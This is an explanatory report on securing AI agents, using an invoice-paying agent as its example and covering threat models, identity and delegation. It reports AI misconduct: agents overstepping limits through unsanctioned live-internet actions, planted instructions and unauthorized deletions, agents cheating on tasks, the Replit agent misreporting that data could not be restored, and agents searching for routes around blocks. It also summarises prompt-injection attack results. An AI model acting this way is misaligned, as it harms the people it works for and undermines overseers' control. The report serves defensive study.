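OpenAI's guide has eight "attack and failure classes", which overlap heavily with OWASP's entries, and no separate class for rogue agents. The renewal would come under "tool misuse and excessive agency", where approved capabilities combine into a business effect nobody intended. The guide pairs each class with a condition to test. For tool misuse, the team should confirm that tool use and chains of actions stay within the scope of the task, which a tester can check without knowing why the agent might exceed it. For prompt injection, the team should confirm that untrusted content cannot authorize sensitive actions.

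OpenAI advises companies to model the agent as an actor in the enterprise, but its suggested starting points mostly treat the agent as an asset to protect. They include keys and tokens that an attacker might exploit, the software and hardware the agent runs on, and tools that could carry an injection. Starting there is sensible because engineers already know how to analyse such components one at a time. But a team that stopped there would protect the payment token without asking whether renewals are part of the agent's job. OpenAI's fuller description of a useful threat model covers that question by connecting the authorized task with the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority it can exercise.

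### Evidence of attacks

The best public measurements of prompt injection come from a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent had a harmless task, such as checking for urgent emails. Participants could write text in one place an outsider might plausibly control. They knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take and could see the conversation up to that point.

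The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's final reply concealed the action from the user. For instance, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary.

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attack attempts by 464 participants, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used business tools, in areas such as finance and online shopping, were more vulnerable on average than coding agents or agents that operated a computer through its screen.

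These rates may overstate or understate the risk a company cares about. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, because real attackers seldom see the agent's conversation or know its tools. But the rates count only attacks that met every condition, which usually included concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the required conditions in roughly half of those. A company that paid a fraudulent reseller has still lost the money if the agent mentions the payment afterwards.

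Low rates also offer limited comfort because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts, compared with eight attempts at 8.5%. Real attempts are not independent, since a mailbox filter might catch repeated emails and a skilled attacker learns from failures. Still, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so the robust models did not become safe once participants had tried the obvious attacks.

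More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success (r = −0.31), but it was not statistically significant. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise concluded that robustness does not correlate uniformly with capability. Differences between developers were larger, which suggests that training matters more than capability.

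Having a second agent approve the first one's payments may not stop an attack if both agents read the reseller's email. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks on other models, those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, so an attack that fools the better model has a fair chance of fooling the other as well. Attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

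According to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan first held the competition in late 2025 and has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions. Newer models still let some attacks through. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model a score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. OpenAI's test differs from Gray Swan's, so these scores don't show how much models have improved. They do suggest that injections in documents are still harder to block than direct ones, and an invoice agent mostly reads documents.

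Attacks of this kind have also worked against a deployed product. Cross cites EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers steal data through indirect injection without any action by the user. EchoLeak is an example of information disclosure. Requiring a clerk to approve every payment would not prevent a similar leak from the invoice agent, because the agent could reveal data while handling an email, before there was any payment to approve.

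### Evidence of harm without an attacker

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious published case. In July 2026, AISI, a government testing laboratory, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project and efforts to deceive people. Nobody had instructed the agents to take these actions, and no outsider had compromised them. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

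Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two, both in one run. Nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, or about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. This figure should not be treated as a rate for agents in general, because AISI had allowed internet access and disabled filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Most of the actions also belonged to one connected line of activity, so they are not 17 independent observations.

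AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. This plausibly explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. Mistaking the internet for part of the exercise is a different error from knowingly dealing with real people, but the affected software maintainer would have had the same problem in either case.

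Later tests indicate that other models behave this way too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a fully simulated version of such a challenge, again without the usual filters. In it, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

Cyber challenges reward agents for getting around obstacles, so they are a poor guide to how agents behave in work such as invoice processing. Research on cheating comes closer to office work. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, and one of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a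 way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The case of the deleted file closely resembles that of the subscription renewal. The agent's task was to free space, and it had the access to do so, but nobody had authorized that particular deletion.

In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company's choice of model for its invoice agent therefore has a large effect on how often the agent takes shortcuts. Multiplying 0.8% by the company's number of invoices would not reliably predict bad payments, however, because Gray Swan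 chose scenarios that can reveal cheating and most invoices offer little reason to cheat. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version tested on a very different task, are a further reason for caution, since they show that one model can do well on one test of conduct while a related model from the same developer does badly on another.

There are many reports of agents misbehaving in ordinary use, but they are weak evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, including overeagerness (43.4%, the largest) and destructive actions (17.2%). It rated about four in five incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody verified the reports, and people seldom post about agents that did what they asked, so the collection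 cannot show how often agents misbehave. It is more useful for deciding what a threat model should include, because overeagerness appears to be users' most common complaint and lists of attacks rarely feature it prominently.

### Harm that enters through the agent's inputs

What an agent reads can lead to harm even when there is no attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In one experiment, Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, when the record was empty.

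The record then led to more cheating. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

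This means a second invoice agent at the company could learn to overreach from the first. If one agent records that it renewed a lapsing service and the payment went through, another agent may read the record and do the same. Cleaning up memory, a defense against attackers in the asset view, would help here too. But a team that looks only for hostile text would miss the note, because it accurately describes what the first agent did.

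Similarly, in AISI's incident, one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. AISI also reports that an agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. The owners of those systems could correctly classify this as an attempted prompt injection by an outside adversary, while AISI could correctly classify it under a different threat model, as a misaligned action by its own agent.

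### What each threat model misses

A team that uses only the asset view assumes an agent is safe unless someone has corrupted it. After an unwanted payment, the team looks for a break-in. If it finds no hidden text, stolen token or altered tool, it may close the case and put the agent back to work with the same permissions. Such an investigation would have found no intruder in AISI's runs.

The actor view tends to miss harm done by something other than the agent. For example, a thief might use the agent's token directly, or a tool might secretly copy the vendor records each time the agent makes a legitimate query. In the second case, the agent's request is within its task, and the damage comes from software that runs after the request is approved.

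The actor view can also lead a team to underestimate risks that someone is trying to exploit. If an agent misreads one invoice in a thousand when nobody is trying to fool it, the company can budget for the errors. But once a reseller finds wording that fools the agent, the same wording may work on the next hundred invoices, and the average error rate becomes a poor guide to the company's losses. Teams therefore need to test an agent against people who are trying to make it fail, not just on a sample of ordinary work.

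Both threat models also miss mistakes in the company's own rules. They compare the agent's conduct with what the delegator wants, but the invoice company may not have decided what it wants. If the finance manager wants lapsing services renewed and the legal department wants to review every contract, analyzing the agent cannot show whether the renewal was overreach.

### Whether the actor view reads motives into faults

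Writers who take the actor view describe agents in language normally applied to staff. They call agents insiders, say that they cheat or deceive, and warn that they might go rogue. A critic could object that these are software faults. If a conventional program pays an invoice twice, engineers look for the bug without asking about the program's motives. Talk of motives might lead companies to waste effort judging an agent's character. It might also let a company blame a rogue agent instead of admitting that it gave faulty software access to its bank account.

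The objection is right about the excuse, but the threat model does not depend on motives. It requires only that the agent has valid access to something that matters and that nobody can predict all the requests it will make. The agent might therefore make a harmful request that the payment system would accept, so something outside the model should check its requests. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that respondents to CAISI justified treating agents differently on much the same grounds, citing non-deterministic reasoning combined with delegated authority, persistent memory and autonomous action over many steps.

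Even if a developer configures a model to give the same answer every time it receives exactly the same text, the next email will contain different text, and nobody can list the agent's response to every possible email in advance. The early access-control papers reasoned similarly about much simpler programs. Lampson wanted to restrict what an undebugged program could give away, and he did not have to assume that the program was malicious.

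How strong a company's controls should be depends on how an agent responds when it is blocked, as well as on how unpredictable it is. If the agent's failures are random, a control with a small gap will stop nearly all of them, because few will fall in the gap. The same control is much weaker if the agent responds to a refusal by trying other routes until one works. AISI describes this second pattern, in which an agent with a difficult objective "kept searching for a way through". A payment limit that would stop a random overpayment of $8,000 would not stop an agent that responded to the refusal by splitting the bill into two payments of $4,000.

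A company can test whether an agent searches in this way by observing its behaviour, without settling whether it has goals in the human sense. A tester can block the obvious route to completing a task, leave a forbidden one open and count how often the agent takes it. If it often does, the company should design its controls as it would against a determined person, even if the cause is an ordinary fault in training.

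## Identity and delegation: on whose authority the agent acts

A payment system can check a request only against the rights of whoever appears to have sent it. If the invoice agent logs in as the accounts clerk, the system applies the clerk's limits and records the clerk's name, and the company's rules for agents have no effect. The company therefore has to decide which identity the agent uses before it can restrict or trace the agent's payments.

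### Four identities for the invoice agent

The quickest arrangement is to give the agent the clerk's login. The company could instead have the agent share a service account, an account for software rather than a person, with other programs. It could also create an account for this agent alone. Or it could give the agent its own identity and have it present evidence that it is working for a particular clerk, which engineers call acting on behalf of a user.

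| Arrangement | Identity the payment system receives | What a thief gains | Can the company cut off this agent alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's login | The clerk | Everything the clerk can do, in every system that accepts the login | Only by changing the clerk's password, which cuts off anything else using it |
| Shared service account | The account | The combined rights of every program on the account | Only by replacing the key in all the other programs |
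| Agent's own identity | The agent | Everything the agent can do, for any task | Yes |
| Agent on the clerk's behalf | The agent and the clerk | What this agent may do for this clerk on this task, until the token expires | Yes, for one clerk or for all |

The asset view is mostly about what a thief gains, and the actor view is mostly about whose name ends up in the record. Having the agent act on the clerk's behalf is the best option for both, but it takes more work to set up, and many companies have not done it.

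NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes it as common for people to share their own credentials with agents. Running an agent on an employee's laptop under the employee's account has the same effect, even if nobody hands over a password. After an unwanted renewal, the company could not show whether the clerk or the agent had made it. The clerk could blame the agent for a fraud the clerk committed, or might be blamed for the agent's mistake.

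Shared accounts often rely on an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. NIST points out that a key does not prove who is using it and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

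Giving the agent its own identity lets the company switch it off without disturbing anyone else, but the payment system still receives no information about who asked for a payment. As a result, warehouse staff who can instruct the agent can also use its payment rights.

To cut off an agent, a company also has to delete its identity everywhere and reassign whatever it owned, as well as cancel its current token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, warns that a compromised agent may otherwise keep its registration and its standing with other systems. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis in which companies had 144 non-human identities for every human one, which makes this cleanup easy to neglect.

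### Exchanging the clerk's token

A program acting on a user's behalf usually relies on OAuth, a standard for giving it limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server, which the company might run itself, issues tokens. These are pieces of data, usually signed, that other systems accept as proof of permission. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another.

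Suppose the clerk logs in and asks the agent to pay the morning's bills. The login gives the harness a token for the clerk. The harness sends this token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, along with a token for the agent as the `actor_token`. It also specifies the target system and the scope, meaning the permissions it needs there.

The authorization server checks that both tokens are valid and that company policy lets this agent act for this clerk. (The clerk's token can include a `may_act` field that identifies who may do so.) The server then issues a new token for the payment system, which might contain the following:

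```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "exp": 1796428860,
  "sub": "accounts-clerk-7",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-1" },
  "scope": "pay-invoice",
  "max_payment": 500
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies the user, and the `act` field identifies the actor. The remaining fields give the issuer, the system that should accept the token, the expiry time and the permissions. RFC 8693 has no field for amounts, so the company has added `max_payment` for its own payment system. The harness attaches the token to the payment request, and the payment system verifies the signature, recipient and expiry time before it checks the amount. The token doesn't have to pass through the model's context, so a hidden sentence in an email can't get the model to reveal it.

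A company could adopt token exchange and still find only the clerk's name recorded against every payment. The specification by Jones and colleagues allows both delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity, and impersonation, in which the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk. The actor token is optional, and the authorization server decides whether to include both parties in the new token.

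If the company cancels the clerk's token at noon, a token that the agent exchanged for it at 11:59 may keep working, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the two. Short token lifetimes reduce this problem, and the sample token in the specification lasts one minute.

Short token lifetimes also limit the damage from theft, since anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. NIST recommends binding tokens to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who finds a token in a log cannot use it without the key. Binding would not stop an intruder who has taken over the harness and can use the key from there.

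### Working out the agent's effective authority

When the agent acts for the clerk, it should be able to do only what the clerk may do, what the agent may do and what the task requires. Its effective authority is the overlap of the three:

effective authority = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope.

For payment limits, the overlap is the smallest number. If the clerk may pay up to $10,000, the agent up to $2,000 and the task allows up to $500, the agent can pay

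min(10,000, 2,000, 500) = $500.

If a trainee with a $300 limit starts the same task, the agent can pay at most $300. If a warehouse worker with no payment rights starts it, the agent can't pay anything. This prevents people from using the agent to make payments they aren't authorized to make, which they could do if the agent had only its own identity.

The overlap has to cover kinds of action as well as amounts. A $400 renewal of the signing subscription is within all three limits. To stop it, the company must exclude new contracts from the task's scope, and the payment system must distinguish a renewal from an ordinary bill. If both look like a payment to an approved vendor, the renewal will go through.

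RFC 8693 supplies the fields for this calculation but does not require anyone to perform it. A payment system that reads only the top-level `sub` field could give the agent the clerk's full $10,000. A broad request can also grant more authority than anyone intended because, as Jones and colleagues explain, a token for several permissions at several systems covers every combination of them. Suppose the harness requests one token to "read" and "write" at both the vendor database and the payment system. The agent needs to read vendor details and write payments, but the token also lets it write to the vendor database and change a supplier's bank account number, unless its own rights rule this out. The harness can avoid this by requesting two tokens, one to read the vendor database and one to write to the payment system.

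Sometimes the agent finds a legitimate $900 bill after the clerk has gone home. South's white paper describes a protocol for such cases, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The authorization server sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work. The clerk can then raise the task's limit to $900, but could not raise it above the agent's own limit of $2,000.

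### Workload identity

Before any exchange, the agent has to prove its identity to the authorization server. Workload identity lets it do this without a stored key, which a thief could copy, by identifying a running program, or workload, from where and how it runs. The main standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and the software that usually implements it is SPIRE.

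SPIRE runs a helper program on each machine. When the harness requests an identity, the helper checks things like the operating-system account the harness runs under, details of the cloud machine and a digest of the harness's software image (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software). If these match an entry the company has registered, the harness receives a short-lived certificate in the invoice agent's name. A rogue program on the same machine would not match the entry, so it couldn't get the certificate just by asking. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production.

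The certificate proves that the program matched its registered description when SPIRE checked it, but not what the program is trying to do. When the agent opens the reseller's email, the machine, the account and the software image all stay the same, so the certificate remains valid even as the model starts to follow the hidden sentence. The check also may not cover the model or its instructions. If the harness calls a model on a supplier's servers and loads its standing instructions from a database, both can change without affecting the digest.

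SPIFFE also works best inside one organisation, because a company can check its own machines but its bank cannot check them. South's white paper describes this as a serious limitation for agents, because they often work across company boundaries.

### Whether an updated agent is the same agent

If the company moves its invoice agent to a new model, rewrites the standing instructions and keeps the old memory, whether it is still the same agent depends on what "identity" means. Otsuka and colleagues separate several possible meanings: the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions, tools and credentials), the running workload, and the authority someone has delegated to it. Restarting the harness produces a new workload with the same model and configuration. Replacing the model may leave the agent's name, tools and credentials unchanged.

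Whether an updated agent counts as the same agent should depend on why the company is asking. An auditor who wants to find every payment the invoice agent made this year needs it to keep the same name across updates. But if the company set the agent's $2,000 limit after testing it with one model, those tests are little guide to how it will behave with the next. In the Gray Swan tests described earlier, even models from the same developer differed widely in how often they cheated, so swapping one for another could drastically change the agent's conduct while all its credentials stayed valid. The agent can therefore keep its name, but its permissions should be suspended until someone has tested the new version.

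Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter proposal that puts digests of the model's parameters and software version into the identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. A company that rents its model over a network cannot compute the parameter digest because it doesn't have the parameters. Memory is even harder to handle. If the digest covered memory, every note the agent saved would invalidate its identity, but if memory were left out, an attacker could plant a false note without affecting the identity.

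It is more workable to record the versions of the model, instructions and tools with the agent's identity, and to record memory separately as an input. South's white paper suggests adding fields for the model, provider and version to an agent's identity token. The company still has to decide which changes require new tests, and the size of an edit is a poor guide. Correcting a dozen spelling mistakes in the instructions probably changes nothing, while adding "make sure our services keep running" might well lead to the unauthorized renewal.

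Copies raise a related problem. If the company runs ten copies of the invoice agent, it needs a credential for each one so that it can stop a single faulty copy, but it may want one spending limit to cover all ten. (How many agents a court would count is a separate question.)

### Authenticated delegation

Token exchange is simplest when one company runs the agent, the authorization server and the payment system. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses agents that deal with outside services. It aims to let any such service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions.

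Their design uses three tokens. An ordinary ID token identifies the user at login. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out the agent's permissions, when they expire and how a service can check whether the user has withdrawn them. In an RFC 8693 exchange, the authorization server issues the token that lets the agent act, whereas here the user's own signature shows that the user chose to delegate.

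Describing an agent's limitations to the services it uses can prevent harm that permissions alone would not. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it all the records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the credentials had included the agent's limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

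They also separate permission for tasks from permission for resources, such as files and databases. Resources are easier to list, so they recommend enforcing resource permissions in a precise, machine-readable form and treating limits written in ordinary language as guidance. A user could write "pay our regular suppliers, but don't touch payroll", and a language model would translate this into formal rules for the user to approve.

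This leaves the hardest case for the invoice agent open. The signing service is a regular supplier and the company account is a permitted resource, so rules about resources would allow the renewal. The company wants to forbid a task, and South and colleagues find structured permissions least suitable for restricting tasks. The company could restrict a resource instead by making new contracts go through a separate system that the agent can't reach, but this works only if the supplier can't renew a contract by accepting a payment.

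South and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Users may have to sign in separately for each service, and the identity provider can track which services their agents visit. Users may miss errors in the translated rules, and prompt injection could lead the translating model to write rules that are too permissive. They leave for future work the question of how reliably models translate such rules.

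### Authority that passes through several agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent passes foreign bills to a treasury agent, which is allowed to pay up to $50,000. The treasury agent exchanges the token it received for a new one. In the new token, the `act` field identifies the treasury agent and contains a second `act` field for the invoice agent, so the payment system receives the whole chain of delegation.

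RFC 8693 tells the payment system to ignore most of that chain when it decides whether to pay. Only the top-level fields and the current actor count, and earlier actors are "informational only". If the first token gave permission to pay without stating an amount, the payment system would compare the clerk's limit with the treasury agent's:

min(10,000, 50,000) = $10,000.

The invoice agent's own limit is $2,000, so it could bring about a payment five times as large by asking another agent to make it. The company can prevent this by writing the $2,000 limit into the token at the first exchange and refusing to raise it later. Engineers call this scope attenuation. If Eₖ is the authority after step k, then

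Eₖ₊₁ ⊆ Eₖ,

so each agent can pass on only what it received, or less.

South's white paper compares two ways to enforce the rule. Each agent can go back to a central authorization server for a narrower token, which makes authority easier to withdraw but adds a delay at every step. Alternatively, formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder of a token make a more restricted version without contacting the issuer. This suits fast-moving groups of agents, but if the clerk cancels the task, there is no clear way to revoke restricted copies already passed down the chain. Limiting the number of operations is a partial remedy. A token good for three payments of up to $500 can cost the company at most $1,500, however late the cancellation arrives. If several agents with separate tokens share one budget, the payment system would also have to keep a running total.

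Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a delegation chain trace authority back to the person who started it when the chain crosses company boundaries. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. If one company's token allows "pay-invoice" and the next company's allows "settle-accounts", a program can't tell whether the second is narrower unless someone has defined both. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, that existing specifications provide useful parts, including the `act` field, but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token.

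South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent could translate a limit into its own terms and send the result back for approval. In their example, a project-management agent forwards a request for financial data to an accounting agent, which replies that it interprets the request as read-only access to two columns of a dataset. The user or the first agent then approves this version. The record of this exchange would be useful later, but if the first agent gives the approval, one language model is checking another's interpretation of a limit that neither set.

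### NIST's identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues considers OAuth, SPIFFE and other standards, and asks for advice on many of the problems above. It asks whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

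The overlap calculation has a gap when an agent combines data from several sources. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine whether the user may see the combined answer. For instance, a clerk at a company might have access to each invoice from a law firm, while the company keeps its total spending on a lawsuit confidential. An agent acting for the clerk could add up the invoices without exceeding anyone's rights at any step.

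The comment period closed in April 2026. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. In NIST's blog post, two specialists also draw on the comments. They conclude that the main problems are old ones, such as shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access, and that existing standards can do much to fix them. They want each agent to have a unique identity bound to the user or system that operates it.

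Many of the companies that answered CAISI's separate request for advice also favour unique agent credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare among them, and finds a consensus that NIST's current digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

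The NCCoE project starts with agents inside companies and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. This is reasonable because a company can choose what identity its own agents present. A business has much less control over agents its customers send, and NIST acknowledges that it may struggle to tell such an agent from a person, especially if the customer has shared a password.

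### JPMorgan and the receiving party's interest

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. "You don't want rogue agents," he told investors (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). The bank's spokesperson described the policy more narrowly, saying that JPMorgan refuses access when it detects an outside agent using a customer's banking credentials, and that it supports data sharing that customers authorize through open-banking providers. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports similar restrictions at other large US banks.

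The customers in these cases may have willingly given their agents permission. But when an agent logs in as the customer, the bank receives only the customer's name, just as the payment system receives only the clerk's. The bank cannot give the agent a lower limit than the customer, and it cannot cancel the agent's login without also locking out the customer. Anyone who steals the login from the agent's operator also looks like the customer. In the access matrix, the customer wants to add a subject to the account's column, but the bank controls who may appear there.

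There is little public evidence that agents have misused this access. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents appeared to exceed customers' instructions, but adds that Reuters could not immediately verify it. A bank could not easily confirm this from its own records, because customers give their instructions to the agent, not the bank. JPMorgan might also have commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents away from its customers. But its objection to shared logins matches NIST's, and it would apply even to an agent that followed its instructions.

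Open banking, the route JPMorgan supports, meets only part of the customer's need. It can let a customer share balances and transactions without handing over a password, but the bank's statement refers to sharing data, not to moving money. To block agents, a bank must also detect them, which is difficult when an agent uses a website through a browser as a person would. South's white paper describes a proposed remedy, Web Bot Auth, in which agents add a cryptographic signature to their web requests. The signature would show a bank which company's platform the agent runs on, but not whether the customer had authorized a payment. Meta, whose personal agent Muse can give advice on users' finances, is working with the software company Sierra on a protocol that would cover both the agent's identity and the customer's permission.

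Other institutions admit agents but restrict what they can do. In August 2026, according to Hong, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to assistants including ChatGPT and Claude. The assistants can analyse a portfolio and place trades that the user approves, but they cannot make payments or withdraw money. Scalable, as the receiving service, has in effect added a fourth limit to the overlap, and the customer cannot waive it.

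## Permission checks: what the agent may do at each step

Scalable Capital bars AI assistants from making withdrawals, whether the attempt results from a hidden instruction, a misunderstanding or a customer's own request. Many other defenses for agents try to keep hostile text away from the model or stop the model from obeying it, but they don't address mistakes the model makes on its own. Companies sell both kinds of control as agent security, so a buyer has to work out which kind a product provides.

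### Shielding the agent and bounding its actions

Shielding controls protect the agent as an asset. A filter searches incoming email for hidden instructions and removes them. Isolation separates the agent's software from other programs, so an intruder in one cannot alter the other. Restrictions on who may edit the standing instructions and saved notes stop an outsider from changing the agent's job.

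Bounding controls govern the agent as an actor by checking each tool call, capping spending or making the agent wait for approval. A $500 cap stops an $8,000 payment even if nobody knows what prompted it. But it doesn't stop a $400 fraudulent payment, which a good filter might have prevented by removing the email that led to it.

Filters tend to look better in tests than they are, because attackers can change their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on five models, first with a fixed set of injections and then with injections adapted to each defense. The filter PIGuard blocked all the fixed injections against GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. PIGuard and a second filter also cut the agents' success at ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text the agents needed. Invoices are hard for such filters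 to handle because they contain legitimate instructions, such as "please pay within 30 days".

### The Replit database deletion

A written instruction works as a bounding control only if the model follows it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. With no attacker involved, the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. According to Lemkin's public posts, it then reported that nobody could restore the data, which turned out to be wrong.

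The freeze existed only as text in the model's context, and the agent's access still allowed it to delete the database. A read-only credential for live data could have enforced the freeze, as could a check that blocked deletions until Lemkin confirmed them outside the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same misjudgment would destroy only test data.

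Instructions are still useful because they can express wishes that no database permission can, such as "ask me before you change the design". But a company should work out what would happen if the model didn't follow them.

### One payment at the enforcement point

Suppose the invoice agent decides to renew the signing subscription for $400, with no attacker involved. The model writes a tool call, and the harness passes it to an enforcement point in front of the payment system. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that authorization belongs here, just before a plan becomes an action in the outside world. They list the inputs to this decision, which for the payment might be as follows.

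| Input | Value for this payment | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Clerk, then invoice agent | Delegation token |
| Operation | Pay | Tool call |
| Target | Company account | Tool call |
| Arguments | $400, signing service, "annual renewal" | Tool call |
| Scope | Bills up to $500 that match an open purchase order | Delegation token and company policy |
| Context | Token still valid, $1,100 left in today's budget | Clock and payment ledger |
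| Provenance | Vendor and amount came from an outside email | Harness |

The company's rule could be:

```
PERMIT  if the token is valid
        and the operation is "pay"
        and the vendor is approved
        and the amount is at most $500 and within today's budget
        and the bill matches an open purchase order
ASK     if only the purchase order is missing
REFUSE  otherwise
```

The renewal meets every condition except the last, so the system asks the clerk whether the agent may commit the company to another year of the signing service for $400. While the clerk decides, the money stays in the account and the agent carries on with the other bills. If the clerk declines, the payment system never receives the request.

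The model writes the operation, target and arguments. The other inputs have to come from systems that the model cannot write to, or a persuasive email could get the model to write the permission as well as the request. For the same reason, the enforcement point should look up the purchase order itself. If it relied on the model's claim that one existed, it could approve the renewal without a purchase order because the model made a mistake or followed instructions in the reseller's email.

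An approval can also become outdated before it is used. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that is approved and queued. The agent's trading limit then falls, but the program that handles the queue may still carry out the order under the old limit. Shajari's design, which has so far been tested only with a simulated broker, gives each approval a version number and rejects outdated ones at the last checkpoint. In the invoice example, a renewal that the clerk approves at ten should not go through after the finance manager freezes spending at noon.

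### When the agent discovers what it needs

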